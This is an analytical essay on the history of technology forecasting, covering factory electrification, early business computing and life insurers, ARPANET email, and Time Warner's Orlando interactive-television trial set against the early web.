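The building was the last thing to change. Old factories had several floors and strong walls because they had to hold up the shafting. Once the shafts were gone, a firm could put up a light single-storey plant in which material moved in a line, and could change the layout without shutting the whole place. David and Wright attribute much of the saving in capital during the 1920s to this change, since the same building and machines now turned out more goods. The ratio of capital to output had been rising for decades, but in the 1920s it fell in fifteen of seventeen major industry groups.

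Nobody collected figures on how many factories used each system. Devine infers from engineers' debates, textbook recommendations and the machines that manufacturers were selling that unit drive became the usual system in the 1920s. The order of the stages is well documented, but the dates are approximate.

### The other changes

A complementary change is another invention, skill or reorganization without which a new technology yields little. The electric motor needed several, including redesigned machine tools. In 1901 toolmakers still built most machine tools to run from a belt. By 1904 several large lathe makers had adapted 30 per cent of their models for individual motors, but an engineer named Duncan complained that designers needed to start again with the motor in mind. A 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor as only a trend.

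Electricity also had to get cheaper. In 1909, 64 per cent of factories' electric motor capacity ran on power the factories generated themselves. Large steam turbines and long-distance lines then cut the cost of power from central stations, and by 1919, 57 per cent ran on purchased power. The price fell substantially in real terms after about 1914, partly because new state regulation freed power companies from the control of individual towns and let them build regional networks. Some power companies also helped factories install motors. From 1905 the Detroit Edison Company lent motors to manufacturers and did the engineering and installation free.

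Economists call the inventing that a technology's users have to do "co-invention". In *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb explain that the first firms to adopt tend to be those that can co-invent cheaply, usually because they have more resources or more experts nearby. They add that economists have concentrated on these costs and rather neglected the benefits, which vary by technology and adopter. Printers, for example, gained a lot from clean, steady power and could put a small motor on a press with little redesign. A car maker had more to gain from electricity in the end, but only by reorganizing the whole plant.

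The last change was in the workforce. War and then the immigration laws of 1921 and 1924 stopped mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 an hour of industrial labour cost 50 to 70 per cent more, relative to other prices, than it had a decade earlier. Employers became choosier and tried to keep their workers longer. David and Wright argue that the new factories suited literate, reliable employees who could learn one routine after another, and that American high schools were producing such workers at the right time. On their account, the productivity surge of the 1920s came from factory electrification and changes in the labour market, two largely separate developments that happened to coincide. Forecasting the surge in 1900 would therefore have required predicting changes in immigration law as well as understanding motors.

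### Why old factories kept steam

Cost alone can delay a better technology, even when everyone knows it is better. Suppose steam power for a factory costs 10 a year to run, plus 4 a year for the engine and shafts, while electricity costs 7 to run, plus 5 for motors and wiring. A firm building a new factory compares 14 with 12 and chooses electricity. A firm with the same information that already owns a working steam plant cannot recover what it spent on the engine and shafts, so it compares 10 with 12 and is right to keep steam.

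The old firm switches when its engine wears out, because it then faces the same choice as the new firm. Until then, it switches only if the full cost of electricity falls below 10. If motors and wiring still cost 5, the running cost would have to drop from 7 to less than 5. A forecaster who knew only that electricity was cheaper would have expected every firm to switch at once, and would have been wrong about the old firms until their engines wore out. New and fast-growing industries adopt first because they are putting up buildings.

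The example leaves out the gain in output. If unit drive let the old firm make 25 per cent more with the same plant, the 12 it paid for electricity would come to 9.6 for the amount it used to make, and it would switch. But much of the gain depended on layout, and an owner with a sound four-storey building would have had to write off the building as well. David and Wright blame the slow adoption before the 1920s largely on old plants like this that were still usable, and say that decade's investment boom gave firms a reason to build new ones. Devine found the same reluctance among firms that had installed their own generators, and mentions a shoe factory in Maine that turned its line shafts with electric motors until 1962.

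The evidence on which industries electrified first only partly supports the argument. According to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, a summary of an essay that David published in 1990, fast-growing industries such as tobacco, fabricated metals and transport equipment were the first to build electric plants, as the example predicts. But Jovanovic and Rousseau found that most of the industries that switched quickly had been heavy users of steam, and so should have had the most to write off. One reason may be that owners could keep their steam engines and use them to turn generators instead of shafts. Between 1899 and 1909, factories increased their steam-driven generating capacity nearly a hundredfold. Printing, which led throughout, was not a new industry. A forecaster would have needed to consider which industries gained most from electricity as well as which were building new plants.

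### The engineers' defence

One fair objection is that engineers foresaw the electric factory and were wrong only about the date. In 1891 the engineer H. C. Spaulding urged manufacturers to drive machines in groups. In 1895 one speaker predicted that small electric cranes would transform the handling of materials, and by 1912 another writer thought the value of clear headroom too well known to need comment. In 1904 the engineer G. S. Dunn was confident that even very small machines would soon have their own motors. This arrangement, called unit drive, became the usual method about twenty years later. These engineers and writers named the right sector and the right machine, and several named the right benefit.

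David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, calls this kind of error "technological presbyopia", after the long-sightedness of age. Enthusiasts picture the distant future clearly but overlook near-term obstacles. He expects the new equipment, skills, laws and habits that a general-purpose technology requires to take decades. He used the comparison to explain why computers had been slow to raise productivity.

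The objection is mostly right, with two qualifications, so electricity does not belong on the list of technologies whose main use nobody foresaw. First, Devine was explaining a change that did happen, so the article naturally quotes people who saw it coming. It also records many who did not, including a General Electric engineer who in 1926 still recommended group drive for many jobs. Second, the engineers were often wrong about the reason for the change. Salesmen first promised savings of 20 to 60 per cent on coal bills, and customers later discovered the larger gain themselves. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as the shafts and belts. Someone who expected electricity to save coal would have looked for small effects in the industries that burned the most coal.

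The specialists who fitted motors made better forecasts than Edison, Ford or Mumford. This seems to conflict with Wise's finding that expertise in a subject did not help forecasters, but the specialists were answering a narrower question. They were asked what a motor would do in a machine shop, while the famous men were asked what electricity would do for civilization.

### Whether the gain was general

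If electricity raised productivity wherever factories adopted it, forecasters could expect the next general-purpose technology to do the same, given time. David and Wright found signs that it did in the United States, where productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major manufacturing categories in the 1920s and capital productivity rose more in industries that had electrified more. Britain followed a similar course, with factory productivity growing by 0.6 per cent a year before the First World War and 1.9 per cent a year between 1924 and 1937, while capital per unit of output fell in every manufacturing group.

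Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its factories were about as electrified as America's. Britain had plenty of old steam plant, so the speed of this change suggests that a lack of cheap electricity had held firms back at least as much as sunk costs had. Britain still gained far less than America did, which David and Wright attribute to schooling and management. Britain's apprenticeships were in decline, and nothing comparable to the American high school had replaced them.

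A later study limits the claim further. In *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, Ristuccia and Solomou (2014) compiled data on electricity use in manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and tested for the productivity bonus that many models of general-purpose technologies predict. They found that the gains varied widely between economies, with no general boost from the spread of electric power.

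This counts against any model in which the bonus arrives on its own after a delay. It is less of a problem for David and Wright, who had already said that the result depends on what else a country has in place. But their account is hard to refute, because any rise in output can be explained by the presence of the complementary changes, and any failure to rise by the absence of some of them. Forecasters can use the theory only if they can identify the missing changes beforehand. Duncan came close to doing this in 1904, when he said that motors would bring no lasting advance until toolmakers redesigned their machines around them.

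## Uses found by customers: computing in business

In the mid-1950s Howard Aiken, a computing pioneer at Harvard, said it would be "the most amazing coincidence" of his life if a machine for solving differential equations turned out to have the same basic logic as a machine for making out a department store's bills. *Bessie* (Ceruzzi) dates the remark to 1956, and *Differential Equations and Department Stores* (Cook, 2021) dates it to 1955. By either date an American company could buy one computer to do both jobs, and clerical work was overtaking scientific calculation as the main use of computers.

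Most of the people who built the first computers knew little about how an office worked, so customers had to find many of the uses themselves. The engineers who fitted electric motors in factories had at least known the machines the motors would drive.

### Two famous underestimates

Copeland (2004) defends Aiken well in *Unfair to Aiken*, arguing that people who mock the remark have ignored its context. Aiken meant that a machine designed for science would be far from ideal for business, because scientists do long calculations on a little data and businesses do short calculations on a great deal of it. Manufacturers drew the same distinction in the mid-1950s, when, according to the Computer History Museum's *Scientific*, the market split into business machines, which worked in decimal because accounts are in dollars and cents, and scientific machines, which had faster memory and longer numbers.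 IBM blurred the distinction in 1964 with its System/360 range.

Aiken was therefore right about the best design for nearly a decade. But a machine can be worth buying without being ideal for the job, and anyone who took his remark to mean that computers would stay out of billing was already wrong.

People also often quote Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, as saying in 1943 that the world needed about five computers. The IEEE Computer Society calls the line "probably apocryphal". IBM thinks it is a garbled version of what Watson's son, Thomas Watson Jr., told shareholders in 1953 about the 701, the company's first production computer for scientific work. IBM had taken the plans to about 20 likely customers, hoping for five orders, and got 18. It had originally designed the machine, then called the "Defense Calculator", for military calculations during the Korean War. According to the website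 History of Computer Communications, IBM had to double the planned rent, and Watson Jr. was amazed when customers paid it.

The quotation may be false, but Rosenberg says that the elder Watson rejected the idea of a large market, and that most people before 1950 thought a few computers would meet the world's needs. He thinks this view was reasonable given the computers of the time. ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, was more than 100 feet long and had 18,000 vacuum tubes, all of which had to work at once.

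Suppose that each tube had one chance in 100,000 of failing in any hour. A machine with 18,000 tubes would run for an eight-hour day without a failure only about 24 per cent of the time. A machine with 5,000 tubes, roughly the number in the Univac computers that companies were buying by 1954, would do so 67 per cent of the time. Few offices would have trusted the larger machine with their payroll, but some might have risked it with the smaller one. On Rosenberg's account, Watson's mistake was failing to foresee how much smaller, cheaper and more reliable computers would become.

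IBM made a similar mistake several years later with better information. According to the Computer History Museum, the company expected to sell 50 units of the IBM 650 computer and made nearly 2,000. The 650 was slower than the large machines but rented for less than $4,000 a month, and it worked with the punched cards that offices already used. By 1958 businesses were using more than 1,100 IBM 650s.

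Computers moved gradually from scientific to clerical work. By early 1955 IBM had installed only about 25 large computers, most of them for science and engineering, but it had orders for 99 large machines designed for administration. In a 1957 survey by the National Office Management Association, 56 per cent of the largest firms with computers used them for engineering calculations, compared with 38 per cent each for payroll and inventory. Firms still waiting for their first computer mostly planned to use it for administration.

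### How life insurers found a use

Life insurance is a detailed example of how customers worked out what computers were for. An insurer's product consists of promises and the records of them, so its main work was processing information. By the end of the nineteenth century the largest firms each had over a million policies, and the industry had been interested in punched-card machines since 1890. Yates (1993), in *From Tabulators to Early Computers in the U.S. Life Insurance Industry*, uses company archives to trace the industry's move to computers.

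Edmund Berkeley, a mathematician at the Prudential Insurance Company, was studying calculating machines by 1941. When he visited General Electric's laboratory the next year, the technicians asked what problems an insurer would want a machine to solve. One asked whether the Prudential would pay between 100,000 and 250,000 dollars for a new machine, and Berkeley said it would if the clerical savings were large enough. He spent part of the war at Harvard, where he learned more about the technology while helping Aiken build a calculator. Berkeley was one of the first people to push for computers in billing, an idea Aiken is now famous for doubting.

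Berkeley returned to the Prudential in 1946 and made 60 visits in five months to discuss what the new machines could do for insurers. In 1947 he negotiated with J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, the designers of ENIAC, who had started a company to build a commercial computer, the Univac. He asked for a machine that could reach any stored number within 20 milliseconds, and they offered one that could do it in less than two.

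Input and output were much harder. Eckert and Mauchly wanted to keep everything on magnetic tape, but Berkeley wanted records that a clerk could read. An insurer does only a few sums for each policy and then has to print a bill, so a fast processor helps little if the printer is slow. The Prudential's contract eventually required devices to copy data from cards to tape and back, which the designers had not planned.

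In 1948 the Society of Actuaries set up a committee to look for uses for computers. Its members, mathematicians who calculate insurance risks, began with their own work, such as studies of death rates. They found too little of it to keep a computer busy, and the same was true of paying claims. They then considered putting every policy on one electronic file, but finding a policy meant searching the tape from the start, and they were unsure whether courts would accept records that nobody could see.

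After four years they recommended premium billing, a dull task with an enormous volume of work. Their plan replaced ten different cards and files with three. Yates concludes that much of the gain came from merging the records, before the computer did any calculations. Merging them was a complementary change, like rearranging a factory after the shafts were removed.

Metropolitan Life had two people on the committee, yet when it received its first Univac in the spring of 1954, it began not with billing but with actuarial statistics, where a delay would not affect policyholders. The punched-card machines for that work cost 225,000 dollars a year to rent, and the company expected the computer to pay for itself in four years. It later ran billing on one of two more machines it acquired in 1956. Franklin Life had about 1 per cent as many policies, too few to justify a Univac for one job, so it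 planned from the start to run billing, dividends and agents' commissions together, and merged twelve files into two.

General Electric had a harder time. In January 1954 it installed the first electronic computer at an American business, a Univac, at Appliance Park, its factory complex in Louisville, Kentucky. Computerworld (2001) reports that the company's consultants expected the machine to run a payroll for 10,000 employees in two hours, but the first attempt had not finished after 40. Programs for scheduling the factory and controlling materials became useful first, near the end of 1955, and by one account the payroll program could not handle the full workload until late 1956. General Electric had chosen the right machine and the right kind of work, but it was wrong about which job would become useful first.

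A forecaster in 1945 who expected computers to go wherever punched cards had gone would have identified the early customers fairly well, naming insurers, utilities, railways and government offices. Life insurers were among the heaviest users of punched-card machines, and they bought a quarter of the Univacs delivered in 1954 and again in 1955. The rule is less useful for predicting which jobs a firm would give its computer, since the actuaries needed four years to settle on billing.

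### Why nobody knew enough

The economist Timothy Bresnahan offers a general explanation for such delays in *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse* (2012), which separates three kinds of knowledge. Technical knowledge is what a firm knows about its own products and methods. Market knowledge is what anyone can learn by looking at what is already on sale. Entrepreneurial knowledge is what one firm knows about another firm's problems and possible inventions before any market connects them. This last kind is usually scarce, because an engineer doesn't know how an insurer sends out bills, and an insurer doesn't know what the engineer's machine might become.

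Bresnahan builds this into a small model. An invention costs *r* to make and is worth *V* on its own. Combined with someone else's invention it would create a further value *J*, of which the first inventor would get a share *s*. The inventor thinks there is a probability *k* of finding the matching invention, and goes ahead if

*V* − *r* + *s* × *k* × *J* > 0.

Suppose a computer and a billing system each cost 10 to develop and are worth 8 alone, and combining them adds 6, which the inventors would split equally. Together they make a profit of 2. An inventor who is certain of the match expects 8 − 10 + 3, a profit of 1, and goes ahead. If each inventor puts the probability of a match at only 0.2, each expects 8 − 10 + 0.6, a loss of 1.4, and neither invention appears. A stronger patent would not solve this, because even if the first inventor could keep all of the joint value, the expected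 gain from it would be 1.2, less than the loss of 2 on the machine alone.

Once one of the inventions exists, others can inspect it, and the probability might rise to 0.9. The second inventor then expects a profit of 8 − 10 + 2.7 = 0.7 and goes ahead. So someone has to build the machine for a use that is worth the cost by itself, even if that use is not the most valuable one.

Computers were first used for military calculation. Physicists and engineers needed artillery tables and, later, calculations for the hydrogen bomb. They knew what they wanted to compute, they could design a machine to do it, and the armed forces would pay. Bresnahan calls this order an "inversion", because the use that customers eventually paid most for came second.

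The scientists then made their work public. The mathematician John von Neumann especially wanted everyone to be able to use the idea of a computer that stores its own program. Firms that understood offices could now see a working machine and judge what it lacked. The best example is IBM, which had sold punched-card equipment to businesses for decades. It had helped Aiken build a calculator, but it waited to see other people's electronic computers before investing in its own for offices. After about 1951 it redesigned the computer around its customers' problems and supplied the printers, storage, software and support they needed.

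Customers found the other uses by experimenting. A firm might start with a program that listed who owed it money, and later build on it to decide which of its customers should get more credit. Because IBM let firms move to a larger computer without starting again, they could expand an experiment that worked. Sales paid for better machines, which made more experiments affordable.

Bresnahan compares this with the minicomputer, a smaller machine that engineers sold mainly to other engineers. Sellers and buyers understood the same problems, so the industry needed no such detour. If this is right, forecasts of uses should be most reliable when the people who build a technology also do the work it will be used for, and least reliable when people in another trade do the valuable work. Bresnahan admits he chose the cases partly because he expected to find scarce knowledge in them, and six examples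 from one industry cannot establish the rule. Still, before the outcome is known, forecasters can at least check whether a technology's builders also do the work it will be used for.

### The spreadsheet

The personal computer followed the same steps. Its first buyers, in the mid-1970s, were hobbyists who wanted a computer for its own sake and would put up with a kit. In 1977, Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen described the typical user as someone at the leading edge of the technology who would become a source of innovation. Ed Roberts, who founded the commercial industry, expected growth in inventory and accounting for small businesses. Ken Olsen, head of the minicomputer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, said in 1977 that nobody would have any reason to want a computer at home.

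People remember Olsen's remark, but Apple's own forecast was not much better. In 1978 the company suggested using the Apple II for games, teaching, household budgets, bookkeeping and stock market charts, and, with extra parts, for controlling the heating, lights and burglar alarm. Games and teaching were already real uses. Home finance took a decade or more to find a mass market, and household controls on personal computers still had not found one when Bresnahan was writing. The Apple II's design reflected the forecast. Its colour display suited games, but its screen was only 40 characters wide, which made it awkward for documents and tables of figures.

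Outsiders found the uses that turned the personal computer into office equipment. Michael Shrayer wrote an early word processor, Electric Pencil, because he needed to print manuals for his other software. Seymour Rubinstein's WordStar later took over much of its business. Dan Bricklin, a business student, conceived VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet, for accounting work, and it went on sale for the Apple II in 1979. A spreadsheet is a grid of figures and formulas in which changing one number updates every result that depends on it. Managers had been recalculating such tables by hand.

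None of them needed Apple's approval, because the company let anyone write software for its machine. Small computer makers had little choice, since they knew they could not think of every use themselves. When offices began buying the machines for spreadsheets and word processing, IBM entered the market, and many of the industry's founders disliked what the industry became.

Bresnahan's claim that everyone in the early industry lacked the crucial knowledge is a little too strong, since Roberts and Apple both mentioned accounting. But they expected small firms and households to do it, and did not foresee that employees of large companies would want computers on their desks. Some later forecasts were better. In a 1985 interview quoted in Macmillan's *Thinking Like a Historian*, Apple co-founder Steve Jobs said that most people would buy a home computer to connect to a nationwide communications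 network, and about ten years later many did.

### People who foresaw the automated office

The use of large computers in business was much less of a surprise than the spreadsheet, because several people foresaw it and acted on it. Eckert and Mauchly studied the Prudential's work in 1947 and identified premium billing as the job where a computer was most likely to save money, five years before the actuaries' committee reported. Berkeley noted that theirs was the only firm that offered to study the insurer's problems free of charge. The market researcher A. C. Nielsen also signed up for a Univac. In Britain, the catering firm J. Lyons built its own computer for office work. The computer ran its first routine job in 1951, three years before General Electric's machine arrived.

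Others made broader predictions. Eindhoven University of Technology's *Prophets of Computing* (2023) describes how people expected computers to transform business management and administration almost as soon as the machines appeared. Bresnahan argues that such forecasts covered everything and so could not guide an investment. This is a fair criticism of the broad forecasts, but Berkeley had named a customer, a job and a price.

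Berkeley told actuaries in 1947 that the new machines cost between 100,000 and 125,000 dollars, which was far too low. The Prudential later agreed to buy one for 150,000, but General Electric paid 1.2 million. Remington Rand, which had bought Eckert and Mauchly's company, saw that it would lose money on the Prudential's order and forced the insurer to give it up in 1951. Berkeley also said that computers would materially reduce clerical work. Office staff at insurers with computers kept growing between 1954 and 1964, though the rate slowed from 4.2 to 2.4 per cent a year.

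Berkeley's foresight is consistent with Bresnahan's argument, because Berkeley had worked on one of Aiken's calculators before he drew up his specifications. It also shows that people can see a use for a machine soon after they see the machine. ENIAC became public in 1946, and Berkeley wrote his first specifications that November. Insurers had working computers eight years later, and most of the delay came from engineering, cost and failed contracts.

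### Where productivity rose

The effect on output took much longer to appear. In 1987, after businesses had used computers for more than thirty years, the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. This became known as Solow's productivity paradox.

Output per hour in American business grew by about 1.4 per cent a year from 1972 to 1995 and about 2.5 per cent a year from 1995 to 2000. The McKinsey Global Institute, a consulting firm's research arm, found in *US Productivity Growth, 1995–2000* (2001) that six sectors, making up less than a third of the economy, accounted for nearly all of the acceleration: wholesale trade, retail trade, securities trading, telecommunications, semiconductors and computer manufacturing. Wholesale and retail trade together contributed about half of the acceleration.

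Two of the six sectors made the technology themselves, so part of the gain reflects faster chips and computers. The retail gain owed a lot to Wal-Mart, which combined large stores and efficient warehouses with bar-code scanning and electronic links to suppliers. Its rivals could buy similar computers, but they caught up only after copying how it ran its stores. Some of the gain in securities came from the stock-market boom and may have had little to do with computers. Even so, large general stores, the kind of business in Aiken's example, turned out to be among the businesses that gained most from computing.

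David blamed the delay on the time firms need to reorganize, as he had for electric factories. Bresnahan and Yin (2010), in *Reallocating innovative resources around growth bottlenecks*, emphasize IBM's dominance. Businesses gained much by building their systems around IBM's large computers, but then found it hard to leave, and progress slowed. Rivals could not compete for those customers directly, so they sold smaller machines to engineers until the machines were good enough for business too. Both accounts may be right, but McKinsey's evidence fits David's better, because gains differed so much between sectors that could all buy the same equipment.

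Forecasters had written a good deal about other uses. In 1966 the Stanford philosopher Patrick Suppes predicted that millions of schoolchildren would soon have a computer tutor as well informed and responsive as Aristotle. In 1969 the department store Neiman Marcus advertised a Honeywell "Kitchen Computer" for storing recipes, at about $10,000, and there is no record that anyone bought one. In 1951 the head of Shell Oil's methods department thought that electronic transmission might eliminate paperwork entirely. Nearly fifty years later, General Electric's appliance division was still trying to eliminate it. When the division removed 1,500 personal printers from its offices, some employees hid theirs in their desks.

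The productivity figures are a poor test of the forecasts about classrooms and kitchens because business-sector statistics leave out government schools and unpaid work at home. Adoption is a better measure, and by it the kitchen computer failed, while school computers spread but did not become tutors like Aristotle. The office forecasts are easier to check. Nearly every office adopted computers, but McKinsey found that hotels and retail banks, which spent heavily on them in the late 1990s, had no matching rise in productivity growth.

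## Forecasts modelled on the older technology: the internet and interactive television

When the first American railways opened in the 1830s and 1840s, people thought of them as feeders for the canals, useful mainly where the terrain ruled out a canal. Rosenberg uses the case to illustrate how people often picture a new technology as a supplement that makes up for a known weakness in the old system.

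People also modelled their forecasts for the telephone on the older technology, the telegraph. Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 patent was titled "Improvements in Telegraphy", and people at first expected businesses to use the telephone as they used the telegraph, for short, exact messages such as the terms of a contract. The telegraph company Western Union turned down the chance to buy the patent for $100,000. In 1915 J. J. Carty, chief engineer of the New York Telephone Company, expected the wireless telephone mainly to extend and feed the wire network, much as Marconi had expected of radio.

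The habit is often reasonable, because old technologies can keep improving or spreading after new ones arrive. Rosenberg notes that some of the greatest improvements in wooden sailing ships came between 1850 and 1880, after iron steamships had appeared, and that they cut the crew a ship needed by two-thirds. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* adds that people expected railways to replace horses, but goods still had to be taken to the station, and the number of horses in Britain kept rising until 1905. Carty was partly right too, since a mobile phone call today usually goes by radio only as far as the nearest mast and then continues by cable.

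### Mail on the ARPANET

The US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) funded the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, which began in 1969 with four sites in California and Utah. Computers were scarce and expensive, and the network was meant to let a researcher at one site use a machine at another. This would get more out of existing computers, much as a feeder line brought more traffic to a canal. According to *Talking Headers*, a history of the network's early mail, the ARPANET's inventors had only this "resource-sharing" in mind, but very little of the capacity ever went to it, and electronic mail took over instead.

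The first half of that claim is too strong. The Computer History Museum's *Email Bibliographic Timeline* (2022) dates the first computer mail program to 1965, and records that in October 1967, two years before the ARPANET opened, people gave mail as one of the reasons for building it. Some people therefore foresaw the use, but the planners did not expect it to become so large.

Most histories support the point about size with a single figure. Hafner and Lyon (2009) write in *Email History by Katie Hafner and Matthew Lyon 4* that Stephen Lukasik, then ARPA's director, commissioned a study in 1973 that found mail made up three-quarters of all traffic. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, tried to trace the figure and asked other historians for help. Their replies, collected in *Was email really already 75% of ARPANET traffic by 1973?* (Haigh, 2020), pointed to a 2011 article in which Lukasik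 attributed it to a 1974 study by the research organization Mitre. Nobody in the exchange could produce the study. Craig Partridge, an internet engineer who has written a history of email, had been asked about the figure years earlier. He answered in *questions on arpane* (Partridge, 2004) that he believed it was right but could not recall how it was collected.

The three-quarters figure also depends on whether the study counted bytes or packets, the small blocks into which the network divides data. Gizmodo's *In the 1970s Email Was Special*, based on an interview with Lukasik, gives the figure as 75 per cent of packets. Three network pioneers whom Haigh consulted thought that mail made up most of the bytes by the end of 1973 but possibly not most of the packets, because people typing commands to a distant computer produce many nearly empty packets. For example, if 60 of every 100 packets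 carried 10 characters of typed commands each and the other 40 carried 100 characters of mail each, mail would be 40 per cent of the packets but 87 per cent of the characters. The three-quarters figure is therefore plausible, but it rests on Lukasik's memory.

There is better evidence that people took to mail quickly. In 1978 two ARPANET veterans, J. C. R. Licklider and Albert Vezza, wrote that by autumn 1973 almost everyone who had helped to develop the network had discovered mail. Ray Tomlinson had sent the first network mail only in 1971, and the programs were still crude. Hafner and Lyon describe messages printing with nothing to separate them, and programs with no "reply" command. Lukasik also recalled that Defense Department auditors complained that ARPA had built a communication system, which was another agency's job.

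The ARPANET fits poorly with Bresnahan's rule that forecasts should be most reliable when the builders of a technology also do the work it will be used for. Its builders were its first users, and they still misjudged its main use. But they corrected the mistake in about two years, while the life insurers took eight years to get from Berkeley's first specifications to a working computer.

By the 1990s people who followed networks had learned the lesson. Nicholas Negroponte, who ran the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in 1995 that email was the biggest single application of networks, as the operators of France's Minitel and the American service Prodigy had learned. *Forecasting the Internet* (Book and Frontani, 2002) includes his remark in its collection of predictions. Americans sent more email than postal mail for the first time in 1996, according to Living Internet's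 *Key Email Features*.

### Interactive television in Orlando

In the early 1990s American politicians and journalists talked about an "information superhighway" that would reach every home. Cable and telephone companies mostly expected it to reach people through their televisions. Kim (1999), in *Deconstructing Interactive TV Networks*, reports that the companies thought interactive television a more concrete and workable plan than the internet, whose growth looked anarchic. The main attraction of interactive television was video on demand, which would let viewers choose a film and start, pause or rewind it. Viewers would also use the remote control to shop, play games and bank.

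The most ambitious trial was the Full Service Network, announced in January 1993 by Time Warner, which owned film studios, magazines and cable systems. Tech Monitor reported that the company planned to serve about 4,000 homes in a suburb of Orlando, Florida, from early 1994, offering films, games, educational programmes and eventually telephone calls. In March 1994 Time Warner postponed the start to the end of the year. The Los Angeles Times' *Time Warner Delays Information Superhighway Test* (1994) attributes the delay to software and terminals that were proving harder to make than expected.

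Next TV's *Orlando Revisited* describes the launch on 14 December 1994. In front of reporters in a hotel ballroom, the chairman, Gerald Levin, ordered two films, bought a pair of Bugs Bunny caps from an on-screen shop and played gin rummy with a family connected to the network. The engineers had a switch ready to start a recorded demonstration if the system crashed, but they did not need it.

Connecting homes was much slower. Only six had service in April 1995, according to *Time Warner delivers full-service video network* (Kotelly, 1995), and Kim counts 62 in June. The network reached its 4,000 homes around mid-1996. Nobody yet made digital set-top boxes, so each home needed a terminal that combined a cable converter with a Silicon Graphics workstation and cost about $4,500.

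Time Warner never disclosed the total cost. Press reports at the end of the trial put it at $300 million to $500 million, or $75,000 to $125,000 a home. That overstates what a commercial service would have cost, because the engineers had to invent nearly every important part. While the trial was running, New York analyst Mark Stahlman put the cost at $15,000 per subscriber, according to The Moscow Times' *Infobahn Still a Distant Prospect*. Jim Chiddix, the cable division's chief engineer, would not give a figure but said a production network would cost far less than a prototype.

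Late in 1994 the research firm Forrester made a more useful estimate, reported in Florida Trend's *Business Beat*, that a typical cable company would have to spend about $1,200 per household to introduce interactive television. A company paying 10 per cent a year for its capital would need $10 a month from each household to cover the interest, before paying for films or replacing broken boxes.

The developers told Next TV that most of the paid services found an audience. Postage stamps were reportedly the most popular purchase, and customers could also order from Pizza Hut. *Time* magazine, which Time Warner also owned, called the network "the most expensive pizza delivery system ever invented". In April 1997 Time Warner announced that it would wind down the trial. Other companies' trials ended at about the same time. Bell Atlantic, a telephone company, had planned 384 digital channels and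 interactive services for Dover Township, New Jersey, but by 1997 it had cut the system back to ordinary cable television. Microsoft's trial near Seattle (Jones, 1997, *The Microsoft Interactive TV System*) had 100 subscribers and closed early in 1997.

### Where use and money came first

Netscape released its web browser on 13 October 1994, two months before Time Warner's launch in Orlando. According to Book and Frontani, the company had 1.1 million users and $17 million in revenue within ten months. Time Warner had connected a few dozen homes by then. Netscape sold shares to the public in 1995 at $28 each, and trading opened at $70.

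Tim Berners-Lee created the web at the physics laboratory CERN in Geneva so that researchers could link new documents to old ones. Mosaic, the browser that Netscape's founders had written as students and staff at the University of Illinois, displayed pictures. Berners-Lee worried that these would clog the network and that people would use a serious medium for fun. Marc Andreessen, one of the students, thought the pictures would attract ordinary users.

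Retail was an early use of the internet but stayed small for a long time. Amazon opened its online bookshop in July 1995. The US Census Bureau's first estimate put online sales at about 0.6 per cent of American retail sales in the last three months of 1999. In 1995 Dave Chalk, a Canadian computer expert, had predicted 5 per cent by the end of the decade. He meant this as a cautious forecast, since he thought people would read reviews online and then go to the shop. Online sales reached 5 per cent in about 2012.

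Advertising grew much faster. *HotWired*, the website of *Wired* magazine, began running banner advertisements in October 1994. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade association, put American spending on online advertising at 267 million dollars in 1996 and about 8 billion in 2000. Search engines attracted users from the mid-1990s but found a good way to make money only when they began selling advertisements matched to users' searches. By the association's figures, search accounted for about 1 per cent of online advertising in 2000 and 40 per cent in 2004.

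File sharing had tens of millions of users before anyone had worked out how to make money from it. Napster, a program that let people copy music from one another's computers, appeared in June 1999, and a lawsuit by record companies shut the service down two years later. It would count as a success if measured by use but a failure if measured by revenue.

### What the press had predicted

Book and Frontani, at Elon University, gathered 244 predictions about the internet. Most date from 1993 to 1995, and they come largely from *Wired*, *The New York Times* and Negroponte's book *Being Digital*. Their appendix lists each prediction under a subject heading, so readers can count the predictions on each subject.

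| Subject headings | Predictions | Share of 244 |
|---|---|---|
| Online shopping and trade, banking, electronic money | 28 | 11% |
| Education | 18 | 7% |
| Medicine | 9 | 4% |
| Entertainment, games, music | 8 | 3% |

The other three-quarters are mostly about society in general, the wiring of the network, politics, privacy and the media. Commerce leads even without the ten predictions about the wider economy. Education comes second partly because ten of its 18 predictions are from two articles, one in *Wired* and one in *The Guardian*.

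The low share for entertainment is surprising, because cable and telephone companies were putting their money there. The sample explains some of this, since writers for *Wired* were more interested in the internet than in cable television. A count of trade magazines for cable engineers would have looked very different. Published predictions are therefore a poor guide to what an industry expects, and its investments are probably a better one.

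Elon University later built a much larger archive of more than 4,200 statements made by about 1,000 people between 1990 and 1995. Its compilers searched by subject and by the names of 200 well-known internet figures, and they acknowledge that Negroponte and Bill Gates are over-represented. Elon's *Understanding Search Fields in the Early ’90s Predictions Database* lists subject headings for gambling, telecommuting and virtual reality but none for search engines or file sharing. The compilers revised the headings after reading the predictions, so the omission suggests that few people had written about either.

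Book and Frontani conclude that the successful predictions far outweigh what the forecasters left out, but this is an impression, since they chose not to score the predictions. The omissions they list include advertising, the companies that sell internet access, the boom in parcel delivery and the collapse of long-distance telephone bills. The collection's only prediction about online chat came from the reporter John Markoff, who thought chat could never be a substitute for meeting in person.

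### Testing the explanation

The language of these predictions fits Rosenberg's account well. Markoff wrote in 1994 of "virtual shopping malls" and of turning the television into a "digital cineplex". Negroponte and the novelist Michael Crichton imagined software that would put together a personal newspaper, and Al Gore imagined a schoolchild connecting to the Library of Congress.

Several forecasts that copied an older technology were good. Electronic mail took its name and much of its form from the post. Online shops work much like mail-order catalogues, and online banks much like ordinary banks. People who pictured the internet as a new way to send mail, shop and bank were right about the sectors and often about the services.

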